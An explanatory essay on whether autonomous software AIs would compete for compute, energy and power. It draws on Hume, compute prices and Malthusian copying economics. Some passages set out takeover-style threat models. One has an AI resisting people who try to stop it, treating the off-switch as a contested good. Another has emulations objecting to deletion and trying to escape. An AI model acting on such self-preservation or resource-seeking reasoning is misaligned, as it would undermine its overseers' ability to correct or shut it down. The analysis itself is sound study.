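# Scarcity and resource competition among software-based AI entities

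## The claim that software would escape scarcity

Software-based AI systems that came to act on their own might compete with one another and with people for electricity, hardware, money and influence, much as people and animals compete for what they need to live. Whether they would is disputed, and the arguments draw on economics, evolutionary biology and the philosophy of property. The answer matters for judging how dangerous advanced AI would be, because many of the more pessimistic forecasts assume that a capable machine would gather resources and power.

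Some writers think that people who expect AIs to compete for resources are projecting human traits onto them. They argue that humans became competitive because food and land were always scarce, and that a mind made of software, which needs neither, would have little to fight over. Their opponents answer that software runs on physical machines, which somebody has to house and power. Both sides use "scarcity", "need" and "power" loosely, and some of the disagreement is only about the words.

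### The terms

A software entity is an AI system that exists as a program and its data. Its operators, or the system itself, can copy it, pause it and move it between machines. A chatbot is a software entity if its operator can start ten thousand copies in the morning and stop half of them at night.

Something is scarce when less of it is available than people or programs would use if it were free. In a rich city centre, for example, parking spaces are scarce but air is not. Scarcity doesn't require hardship. A company that owns a billion dollars' worth of computers still faces scarcity if its engineers would use twice as many.

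A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with an hour of processor time. It is non-rival if everyone can use it at once, as when a million programs read the contents of the same file without changing them. A software entity's code is non-rival, but the compute it runs on (processor time and the memory and hardware needed to use it) is rival.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses plastic spoons as an example. Hardly anyone has a final goal that involves a chemical plant, but chemical plants make the plastic that other factories turn into spoons, and people use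 the spoons to eat the food they wanted.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even against the wishes of others. The administrator of a computer cluster has power over every program on it, because she can stop any of them.

Competition is wanting the same rival good, and conflict is trying to get it by force, theft or sabotage, with losses to both sides. Two programs that bid for the same hour on a processor are competing, and they are in conflict if one crashes the other to get the hour.

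### Scarcity and human rivalry

The usual story, roughly, is that scarcity over many generations left people with appetites and suspicions that persist even when food is plentiful. In a bad season, those who had stored or seized food outlived those who had not. Good land near water ran out long before land in general did. A rival who won a mate or a position at the top of the group left others without that mate or position.

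That is more a sketch than a finding, and growth would not end every shortage it lists. A larger harvest ends a shortage of food, but growth cannot end a shortage of top ranks, because a rank is worth having only while others rank lower. The sketch also allows that people may compete either because something is scarce now or because it was scarce for their ancestors and the habit stayed.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asked how scarce things must be before people need rules about what belongs to whom. He began by imagining a world where everyone has, without work, whatever they could wish for. Nobody there would invent property, he argued, because anyone who lost a thing could simply take another just as good. For the same reason, people already leave air and water in common, and a country with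 more land than its inhabitants can use but very little water might have property in water and none in land.

Hume then considered the opposite case, extreme scarcity. After a shipwreck or in a starving, besieged city, people seize whatever will keep them alive, and he thought the strict rules of property lapse there too, because following them no longer helps anyone. So the rules arise only under moderate scarcity, where nature gives little freely but labour and order can produce a great deal.

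Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, distinguishes three kinds of goods by whether others can take them. Nobody can take the satisfactions of the mind. An attacker can ruin someone's bodily advantages but gains nothing by it. Possessions can pass from one person to another without loss, and there are not enough of them to meet everyone's desires. Compute fits the description of possessions well. The content of a file fits none of the three, because whoever copies it gains it and the owner still has it.

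Two further points in the *Treatise* matter for any argument that starts from scarcity. One is that Hume measured scarcity against "the wants and desires of men". It is a ratio, so abundance can come from a larger supply or from smaller wants. He also described the desire to acquire goods for oneself and one's friends as "insatiable, perpetual, universal", which sits awkwardly beside his land of plenty: if the desire really has no ceiling, no supply is ever enough. (He thought vanity fairly harmless by comparison, and he treated the attraction between the sexes as the beginning of society. Mates and status, then, do little of the work in his account.)

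Hume's explanation depends on limited generosity as well as scarcity. He argued that if everyone cared for strangers as much as for themselves, property would be pointless however little there was to share. In his account, conflict requires both conditions, so removing either one would end it.

On Hume's account, moderate scarcity gives rise to property only among parties who can do each other some harm or some good. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans would owe them gentle treatment, but no rules of property would protect them, and they would have to give up whatever humans wanted.

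### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the claim about software runs as follows.

1. Human rivalry over resources and power comes from scarcity.
2. Software entities do not need the things that humans lack.
3. So software entities would have little reason to compete for resources or power.

The main example is *Singularity and the Anthropocentric Bias*, an essay by the Croatian software entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic that was drawing replies by May 2015. The bias is the habit of imagining a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as a kind of person with a person's needs. According to Svedic, species come into conflict if they compete for the same resources, or if one of them irrationally damages its own long-term survival, as humans do when they pollute the planet. He expected a superintelligence to meet neither condition, because it would be more rational than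 people and would need different things.

The second of those expectations rests on a comparison of habitats. Humans need mild temperatures, air, fresh water and soil, while computers do well in places where people die. Polar cold helps with cooling, a vacuum is useful for manufacturing electronics, and strong, constant sunlight suits solar panels. A superintelligence could operate in deserts, on the ocean floor and in deep space, and because it does not age, a journey of several hundred years to a nearby star would be no great obstacle. World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), a critical reply, compares humanity's position to that of bees. A builder of launch pads might destroy a hive or two in the way, but would bear the bees no ill will and would remove no more of them than necessary.

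When a journalist sent him the essay, Yudkowsky said that people would probably want to stop such a machine soon after it appeared. An attempt to stop it could give the machine a motive for conflict. The final say over whether a program keeps running is a rival good, since the program and its owners cannot both have it. An entity with no interest in farmland could still compete with people for that control.

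World of Weird Things replies that an AI would need a great deal of space and energy, and that humans will still control both when such an AI first appears. It would have to start in a building someone owns, not at the pole or in orbit, and deal with the owner before it could go anywhere else. The blog, though otherwise scornful of Yudkowsky, agrees with him here and considers conflict more likely than a quiet separation. It also complains that both men leave out how anyone would build the machine. This seems fair, since what a software entity needs, and whether it wants to relocate at all, depends on how it is built.

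Apart from any doubts about polar data centres, the argument has two gaps. Premise 2 says that software entities do not need what humans lack, but the conclusion requires that they lack nothing themselves. They could have no use for the resources humans are short of and still compete with one another for different ones. Svedic's first condition for conflict between species, that they share requirements, also counts against the conclusion, because two copies of one program have identical requirements and so meet it as fully as any two entities could. His essay concerns a superintelligence and humanity, and gives no reason to expect peace between one software entity and another.

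Premise 1 has a similar problem. Even if scarcity explains rivalry among humans, something else might produce rivalry in a different kind of agent. The conclusion follows only if the premise means that scarcity is the only source of rivalry, or at least that other sources produce little rivalry without it. Hume would have accepted this for humans, provided that abundance satisfied their every desire. Whether any abundance would satisfy a software entity depends on what it wants.

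### How much scarcity the claim denies

Writers who make the claim, or something near it, deny different amounts.

The weak version of the claim is that software entities face scarcities, but different ones from ours. The economist Anton Korinek agrees, but doesn't find this reassuring. His framework, which Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes, treats humans and intelligent machines alike as goal-oriented entities that absorb scarce resources to maintain themselves, food for humans and electricity for machines. Svedic's essay also fits the weak version, since a machine that seeks out cold and sunlight needs cooling and power. The weak version gives reason to expect peace with humans only to the extent that the two sets of needs don't overlap.

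In the middle version of the claim, scarcity is real but too mild to make anyone ruthless. *AI Futures*, a set of notes for a story that its author was still revising in 2023, is an example. It attributes excessive power-seeking to a "fear of scarcity" left over from the human past, and says an independent artificial general intelligence (one that acts on its own and matches humans across the board) would not have that fear. According to the notes, such an AI also would not need to compete with people, given the resources of the solar system. The notes accept that some scarcity would remain and recommend markets for dealing with it. In one example, many people want the newest phone, and the AI allots it by ranking or by a weighted lottery. The AI in the story ends up controlling most of the wealth and land, even though it has no fear of scarcity. The author expects it to be kind, mainly because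 it is curious about humans and partly because scarcity is mild.

The strong version of the claim is that software entities would face no real scarcity. Few people state it outright, but the writer quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *a celebration society will emerge as abundance becomes civilizations natural state* comes close. He predicts that a self-aware AI would take very little interest in the physical universe, because it would think so fast that physical events would seem frozen. He also expects humanity's "scarcity game" to end. The standard reply distinguishes final goals from instrumental ones. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI that cared only about digital things for their own sake would still find matter and energy useful for making more of them.

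Another argument for the same conclusion depends on what software wants, regardless of supply. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador similarly argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that drives such as survival came from evolution and need not accompany intelligence. If they are right, a software entity could lack resources without caring about the shortage.

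### What would settle it

The conclusion needs a strong reading of premise 1, which fails if entities that never evolved would still want more resources as a means to their other goals. It also matters whether programs that reproduce and compete for processor time come to behave like rivals, because software could then develop the human problem without a history of hunger. Some experiments test the link between scarcity and rivalry directly by giving a limited supply of something to language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools or a simulated world, where they repeatedly choose actions.

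If space holds as many resources as the middle version supposes, the step to the conclusion still depends on whether that abundance would remove the reason to take what humans have on Earth. Competition need not become conflict, so someone could reject the whole argument and still expect peace if trade or agreement leaves both sides better off than fighting would.

Premise 2 is mostly a matter of engineering and arithmetic. Cases in which AI agents already earn, buy or take computing resources show whether software has needs in practice, and the effect of copying shows how long a surplus would last. But the strong version depends on the simpler question of whether one program left running on one machine uses up anything that someone else could have used.

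## What a running program uses up

Even a single running program uses up resources that someone else could have used, starting with the machine's time. People overlook this because the same program uses almost nothing when it is just stored as a file.

### The file and the running copy

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) bases a theory of growth on the difference between designs and the things people need to carry them out. A firm pays its engineers once for the design of a disk drive. To double its output, it has to build a second factory and hire a second workforce, because these are rival, but it can reuse the design, which is non-rival. Romer knew that a design is always stored on some sheet of paper or disk, but he thought this hardly mattered because copying a design costs so little compared with creating it.

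He contrasted the design with the ability to add, a human skill that is rival because it is tied to one body. A person who can add cannot be in two places or work on many problems at once. Teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die.

A software entity has some features of each. Its skills are stored in a file, so a second copy needs no teaching, and the file can outlast any particular machine. But however many copies of the file exist, none does any work until a machine runs it, and a running copy depends on its machine as much as Romer's adder depends on a body.

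### What two programs take from each other

Suppose two programs share one machine. Roughly speaking, a processor core works through one program's instructions at a time, so the operating system gives each program short slices of time, and one program can't use a slice given to the other. Neither program can save unused processor time for later.

Memory holds the data that programs are working on, and each program takes up part of it. If one program fills 60 of a machine's 80 gigabytes, a second program can use only the other 20, even while the first is idle. Once memory runs out, the system has to move data to a much slower disk or shut a program down. Disk storage also fills up, but it is far cheaper per gigabyte, it keeps its contents without power, and two programs can share one copy of any file that neither of them changes.

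Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move over a network or between memory and processor. When two programs that could each fill a connection share it, each gets about half. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that one calculation on a 16-bit number takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching all 16 bits therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as calculating with them.

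When a program closes, other programs can reuse its memory, but the electricity it used has turned into heat and can't be reused. That heat has to be removed, because a chip that gets too hot slows down. One program can therefore slow another that runs on a different core of the same chip, even if they share no data.

The hardware is used up more slowly. Owners of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) commonly assume a useful life of six years, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. That is about 52,600 hours. Two programs that share a GPU divide those hours between them, and someone eventually has to buy a replacement.

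Reliability can also be scarce. *Cyclovores*, a blog post about what programs might compete for in a purely computational world, distinguishes a small guaranteed supply of processor cycles from a larger supply that might stop. Buyers of computing now make a similar distinction. In late 2026, S&P Global Energy launched daily prices for GPU time, with separate prices for on-demand service and service the provider may interrupt.

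### A thousand copies

Copying a 200-gigabyte language model file a thousand times takes time and 200 terabytes of disk space, but it is often unnecessary because a thousand programs can read the same file.

Suppose that one copy running at full speed fully occupies one H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, one copy costs about $24,000 a year and a thousand copies cost $24 million. If the thousand copies share one H100 equally, each gets 3.6 seconds of every hour, and a job that would take a day on a dedicated H100 takes nearly three years.

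In general, let C be the compute available and c the running cost of one copy at full speed, meaning the compute it takes to keep that copy active. If N copies need more than there is, each runs at a fraction of full speed

s = C / (N × c).

The owner can have more copies or faster ones, but N × s, the total work done, stays the same.

The estimate that a thousand copies use a thousand times the resources of one is right for a machine that is already full, but too high for one that is half empty. To write each word or piece of a word, a language model has to fetch its parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory, and much of the processor may be idle while it waits. Operators use that idle time by letting one fetch serve many copies at once, so the first few dozen copies on a GPU can take far less than a few dozen times the machine time of one copy. The saving ends when the processor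 has no idle time left. Each copy also needs its own memory for the conversation or task it is working on, which it can share only where the text is identical.

### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum for part of the energy bill. To erase a bit, a machine has to put a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 into one fixed state. Two possibilities become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, and they ordinarily gain it as heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the resulting minimum in 1961:

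E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the error doesn't matter in an order-of-magnitude estimate. A few philosophers of physics dispute the derivation, but experimenters have measured heat close to the predicted value.

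Real chips use vastly more, as the figures from Ho and colleagues show.

| Step | Energy in joules | Multiple of kT ln 2 at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One 4-bit calculation on the best possible conventional chip | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 74,000 |
| One 16-bit calculation on a chip of about 2023 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 52 million |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.7 billion |

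The multiples overstate the waste somewhat, because one calculation erases many bits. A chip also needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and it uses much more to charge its own wires. Allowing for all this, the best possible conventional chip would be about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, designers would reach the limit around 2044, but if the estimate of the limit is off by a factor of ten, the date would move by nine years.

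Zeljko Svedic pictures machines moving to the poles. A cold climate saves money on cooling. It also lowers Landauer's minimum, but at minus 50 degrees Celsius the minimum is only a quarter lower than in a warm room, and present chips use so much more energy than this that the change would make no difference to them.

A reversible computer could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because it uses only steps that can run backwards. The output of each step determines its input, so no bit is lost. An ordinary AND gate, by contrast, takes two bits and outputs one. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate has lost the information about which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit, and says it also needs circuits that recover the energy of their signals.

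Reversible computing would reduce the energy and cooling a program needs, perhaps by a very large factor, but an hour of processor time used by one program would still be unavailable to others. The circuits save energy by moving charge slowly, so the same work needs more hardware or more time. The program also has to keep its intermediate results, which fills memory, or undo them step by step, which takes more processor time. If it keeps taking in new data, it eventually has to erase bits to make room, which uses energy. Ho and colleagues leave reversible machines out of their estimate because chip makers would have to redesign their devices substantially to build them.

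### Electricity, memory and prices in late 2026

A resource can be rival without being scarce. Two people cannot lie on the same patch of sand, but nobody has to compete for space on an empty beach. Compute is rival, and in late 2026 it was also scarce enough that users had to compete for it.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose 50%. The agency expected data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises that forecast to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

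Builders are short of electricity at particular sites by particular dates, but the world as a whole isn't short of electricity for AI, since even the 2030 figure is only around 3% of what the world is likely to use. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can supply, and the IEA doesn't expect all of it to be built. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory, and the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into one unit among the bottlenecks.

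Memory was probably the clearest shortage. The world's makers of DRAM, the chips used as main memory, earned 369% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier but shipped only about 4% more, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price must therefore have been about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. The IEA expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, to last until at least the end of 2027.

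Reports differ on whether supply was also shrinking. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less for two to three quarters. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing. TrendForce's view fits the shipment figures better, but there was a shortage in either case, because demand had grown faster than even a slowly growing supply.

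The rivalry extends to single components such as memory. Nvidia was reportedly considering cutting the memory stacks on its coming Rubin Ultra chip from 12 layers to 8, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of memory would be enough for 50% more chips.

GPU rents rose as well. Between January and October 2026, the hourly price of Nvidia's H200 went up 160%, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. These figures deserve some caution because they come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, but other price reports also show increases. By 28 November, an hour on the newer B200 cost $9.52, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

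The best evidence on the other side is that the same work keeps taking less energy and money. The IEA found that the energy AI uses per task has fallen at least tenfold a year. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of using a large model fell 39% in one month. A software entity that only answered simple questions could soon do so for almost no money.

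But people have so far used the savings to do more. Paid use rose 79% in the month when prices fell 39%, and total spending went up. Some newer uses, such as video generation and long agent tasks, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. By Hume's measure, a tenfold gain in efficiency ends a shortage only if wants grow less than tenfold.

These prices reflect the plans of human companies, and a shortage can end. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected memory prices to rise by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Even a glut would not make compute free, because each hour of it would still use electricity and part of a machine's working life.

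### What software can do without

The claim that software escapes scarcity is true of several human needs. A software entity doesn't eat, so it doesn't need farmland. A human body runs on about 100 watts, which it has to get from food. An H100 GPU draws several times that, but it can run on electricity from any source.

Software entities also mostly avoid ageing. The hardware wears out, but the operator can move the file to a new machine, and the entity keeps everything it had learned. Romer's points about skills dying with their owner and the cost of training a second person don't apply to them. A human engineer needs years to become a doctor, but a software entity may need only a new file once someone has paid to train the first entity with those skills.

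A running AI program needs very little floor space. One rack in an advanced data centre is about the size of a large refrigerator and can run many copies. By 2027, however, such a rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the building would have to remove as much heat from it as 30 gas boilers produce.

The most important difference may be that software can be paused. A person who gets no food for two months dies, but a software entity that gets no compute for two months can resume exactly where it left off if somebody has kept the file. It need not become as desperate as the people in Hume's shipwreck, which is a good reason to expect its shortages to be milder than ours.

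Pausing has its own drawbacks. An entity that wanted to win a contract or prevent an accident may be restarted too late. While paused, it can't defend itself, and it depends on someone else to start it again. If it pays for its own compute, it also earns nothing during that time.

Running more slowly avoids some of these problems but saves less than one might expect. A copy running at a tenth of full speed needs about the same total processor time to finish a job, and it occupies memory for ten times as long unless the system keeps moving its data to disk and back. None of this matters much to an entity with no deadlines or rivals. An entity proving a theorem, for example, can wait until night, when computing is cheaper. It matters more to an entity trying to outbid another trader, because it can't wait.

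### Information that stays scarce

Free hardware would not end every shortage, because owners can still keep others from using some informational goods. Romer called this excludability and distinguished it from rivalry, which is whether one person's use of a good limits another's. Everyone could use the same program at once, but encryption or copyright can keep most of them out. A software entity might therefore lack something that its owner could share without losing the use of it.

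Secrets are the extreme case because they lose value as they spread. If one trading program discovers a pattern in share prices and a second program learns it, both can trade on it, but the profit shrinks as more traders use it. This gives the first program a reason to keep the pattern secret and the second a reason to steal it, however much compute they have.

A program can copy an access key in a moment, but the key controls a rival resource, meaning that one program's use leaves less for others. If two programs hold the key to the same cryptocurrency wallet, whichever spends the balance first leaves nothing for the other. A shared password to a computer cluster can give both programs access until one of them changes it.

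A name works only if it points to one thing. Two programs can't both receive the traffic for the same web address, however large the internet grows. Top ranks in a human group are limited in the same way. *Cyclovores* adds that a program could disrupt others by taking the names they use to find each other.

Attention is also scarce. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A software entity can partly avoid this shortage by running more copies to do its reading, but the copies need compute, which is scarce too. Human attention is harder to expand, and programs that try to get people to buy something or vote for someone will compete for the same waking hours. Kirgis also expects that as machine-written text becomes cheap, assurance that anyone stands behind the words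 will become scarce.

### Is there a digital realm?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even an AI with purely digital interests would need physical resources, because there is no digital realm apart from physical infrastructure. A simulated garden, for example, is a pattern of charges in memory chips and lasts only while the chips have power.

The supplement adds that creatures routinely exploit places they don't care about. Humans evolved above ground and have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres down, but they dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal. They don't eat silage (fermented grass), but they make a lot of it for their cattle. The supplement's examples for an AI include cooling overheated processors and launching probes to collect more resources.

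The point about infrastructure is stronger than the comparison with mines, because it applies to any AI whose goal requires it to run. The comparison with mines also assumes that the AI wants a lot of resources, since humans dig so many mines because they want so much metal. An AI with a satiable goal, one that limited resources can meet, might want very little. For example, an AI that wanted only to finish one proof could perhaps do it on a single rented machine and then stop.

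A very fast AI would still depend on hardware, even if physical events seemed frozen to it, as the writer quoted by Imagining the Digital Future expected. A mind that runs a thousand times faster uses about a thousand times as much compute each day. If it ran short of electricity and a new grid connection took four years, it would have to slow down, pause, or wait what felt like four thousand years.

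## How copying can use up a surplus

Suppose a copy of a software entity rents a GPU for $24,000 a year and does work worth $100,000 in that time. Its owner, or the entity itself, is left with $76,000, which is enough to rent three more GPUs. Three new copies can start work the same day because they already have the original's skills. The four copies then need customers for four times as much work, and they will probably have to charge less to find them.

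The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human populations tend to grow until food per person falls to roughly the amount needed to survive. The same reasoning applies to software, with running cost in place of food. As long as one more copy brings in more than it costs to run, someone can gain by making it. Each new copy adds less than the one before, because the number of customers and building sites doesn't grow with the number of copies. Copying therefore stops only when the latest copy adds no more than its running cost. The older copies then earn no more than the latest one, because customers won't pay extra for an identical copy.

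### A worked example

Suppose that N copies together bring in

total income = 200 × √N

dollars an hour, and that each copy costs $1 an hour to run. The square root is just a simple way to make returns diminish: 100 copies bring in $2,000, but it takes 400 to bring in $4,000. One more copy then adds about

w = 100 / √N

dollars an hour, which is also the most that competing copies can charge. With 100 copies, w is $10, so making more is very profitable. With 2,500 copies it is $2. At N = 10,000 it is $1, and copying stops, with every copy earning exactly what it costs.

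Suppose engineers halve the running cost to 50 cents. Each copy briefly has 50 cents to spare, so copying resumes until there are 40,000 copies, each earning 50 cents. Richer customers would have much the same effect. If total income were 200 × √N and the running cost were still $1, copying would also stop at 40,000. Lower running costs and higher demand support more copies, but no copy is better off once copying stops.

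Part of the surplus remains, but it goes to the owners of things nobody can copy, such as land, patents or a well-known brand. The 10,000 copies bring in $20,000 an hour but earn only $10,000, and these owners receive the other $10,000.

Hardware may run short instead. If the available machines have room for only 2,500 copies, each copy adds $2 an hour, and the people who want to run copies will bid the price of a machine up to $2 an hour too. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects something like this, with the price of computing rising to meet falling wages. The copies again have no surplus, and the machines' owners collect the difference.

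### How fast copies fill new room

A population that starts with one copy and doubles every day fills room for 1,000 copies in ten days. Ten times as much room would add only 3.3 days, because 3.3 doublings multiply a number by ten. A million times as much room would add 20 days.

Expanding into space would not change this for long. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, points out that the volume travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of a steady expansion, that volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would need about 10³⁰ times as much room.

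The number of copies couldn't keep doubling every day, because copies need machines to run on. Copying a file takes minutes, so copies could fill idle machines within days. After that, their number could grow only as fast as people or robots built hardware, and a chip factory takes years to build.

In the long run, whether copying uses up a surplus depends on whether it outpaces economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson made this comparison in a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Uploaded memories*. In recent centuries, economies have doubled about every 15 years, faster than people could raise and train children, so incomes have risen. For millennia before that, economies took about 900 years to double, so population could easily keep pace and most people stayed near subsistence. Hanson expected copying to outpace growth even in an economy that doubled every year.

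### Emulated workers

Hanson had set out the economics five years earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it before anyone can design a human-level AI from scratch. The model, called an emulation, behaves as the original person would. Its owner can copy it, and each copy starts out as a trained adult.

His example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with no possessions. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires it to earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even start in debt for the price of its own hardware and still consider itself better off for existing.

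Lawyers who reason this way keep agreeing to be copied until wages fall to the lowest they will accept. Hanson argued that a few such lawyers are enough to push wages for contract law down to nearly the lowest that any one of them accepts, provided they don't conspire to keep wages up. Copies of the lawyer who accepts the least would then make up a large share of the profession, and many other lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen.

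Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his word for an emulation. He gave Gizmodo a formula for an em's wage, which is the sum of three amounts:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job

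The more copies share the cost of training, the less each has to earn to cover it. If training costs $1,000 an hour when spread over the life of the skill, and 10,000 copies share that cost, each copy has to earn an extra 10 cents an hour.

Hanson didn't think this outcome was particularly grim. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the firms that lend to emulations could stop working and still get richer. A poor copy would exist because its original preferred many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. An economist writing for Econlib restates this view, saying that humans stay well above subsistence while the far more numerous machines earn just enough to keep running.

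The optimistic part of that forecast depends on how ownership is distributed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say that wages could fall towards what a machine needs to subsist, which might be too little for a human or for an older digital mind that uses its hardware less efficiently. A human with no capital would then need support from others, as would many digital minds. Because the number of digital minds could keep growing, Shulman and Bostrom call their claims on public support effectively insatiable.

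They also give a reason humans might lose an argument over who should get the support. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the digital minds would sustain 120 times as much life. That ratio is only an illustration, but they expect supporting a digital mind to become far cheaper than supporting a human.

None of this has to happen early. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy where machines at first do only the few jobs they are best at, which makes human workers more valuable. Wages fall only later, when machines take over most jobs.

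### Who decides and who pays

The example with 10,000 copies assumes that many owners compete and that each pays for its own copies. The result is quite different under other arrangements.

Suppose the copies share their total income equally, and anyone may add a copy to the pool. With 10,000 copies, each receives $2 an hour. A newcomer would also receive about $2, although it adds only $1 to the total, and the other dollar comes out of the existing copies' shares. Newcomers keep arriving until there are 40,000 copies, at which point each receives $1 and no surplus remains.

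| Arrangement | Copies | Hourly income per copy | Hourly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may add copies to a shared pool | 40,000 | $1 | None |
| Many owners compete and pay for their own copies | 10,000 | $1 | $10,000, to owners of land, patents and so on |
| One owner controls all copying and sells the work | 2,500 | $2 | $2,500 to that owner, $5,000 to owners of land, patents and so on |

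*Superintelligence* recommends against letting new minds draw on a shared pool of resources. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thought the population would then probably grow until the resources ran out, but that parents could prevent this by supporting their offspring from their own resources. This stops newcomers from living at strangers' expense but not from undercutting strangers' wages, so it reduces the population to 10,000 but leaves each copy's income at $1.

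A single owner of all the copies would make more money by stopping at 2,500. Further copies would still earn more than they cost, but they would lower the price of the other copies' work. If the same owner also held the land and patents, it would run 10,000 copies and keep the whole $10,000.

Companies currently decide how many copies of their models to run, pay the running costs and keep any profit. A copy typically receives no income. The Malthusian mechanism still applies to the companies, since competition between them can bring the price of an hour's work down to the cost of computing. But it doesn't follow that the copies want anything or compete on their own behalf. They would need to control money themselves, or have goals that more compute would serve, for that to be true.

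### Copies that act as one

Copies might also avoid competing because they want the same thing, but this depends on what their goal refers to. If two copies both want a certain theorem proved, either can give up its machine when the other is closer to a proof. But if each wants to keep itself running, they are rivals for the last free machine, even though their goals are worded identically.

Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that economic pressure would favour cooperative emulations. He calls a group of them a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, start that copy afresh for each short task and delete it afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the most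 successful. Self-interested workers would object to being deleted and might try to escape.

Shulman argued that a superorganism whose members shared stable values could also refrain from excess copying, keeping its profits high without patents or courts. In the worked example, it would stop at 2,500 copies and earn $2 an hour for each. He also thought shared values could be cultivated. An emulation that made two copies and cared about both equally would want them to care about each other, since otherwise one might harm the other. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

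This kind of restraint works only while the group has no serious rival. If a second superorganism can do the same work, it can take the customers the first has priced out. Shulman expected even a modest productivity advantage to let one lineage outbid others for computing until the others could no longer afford to run. Copies that act as one therefore don't compete within their family, but families can still compete with each other, with more at stake.

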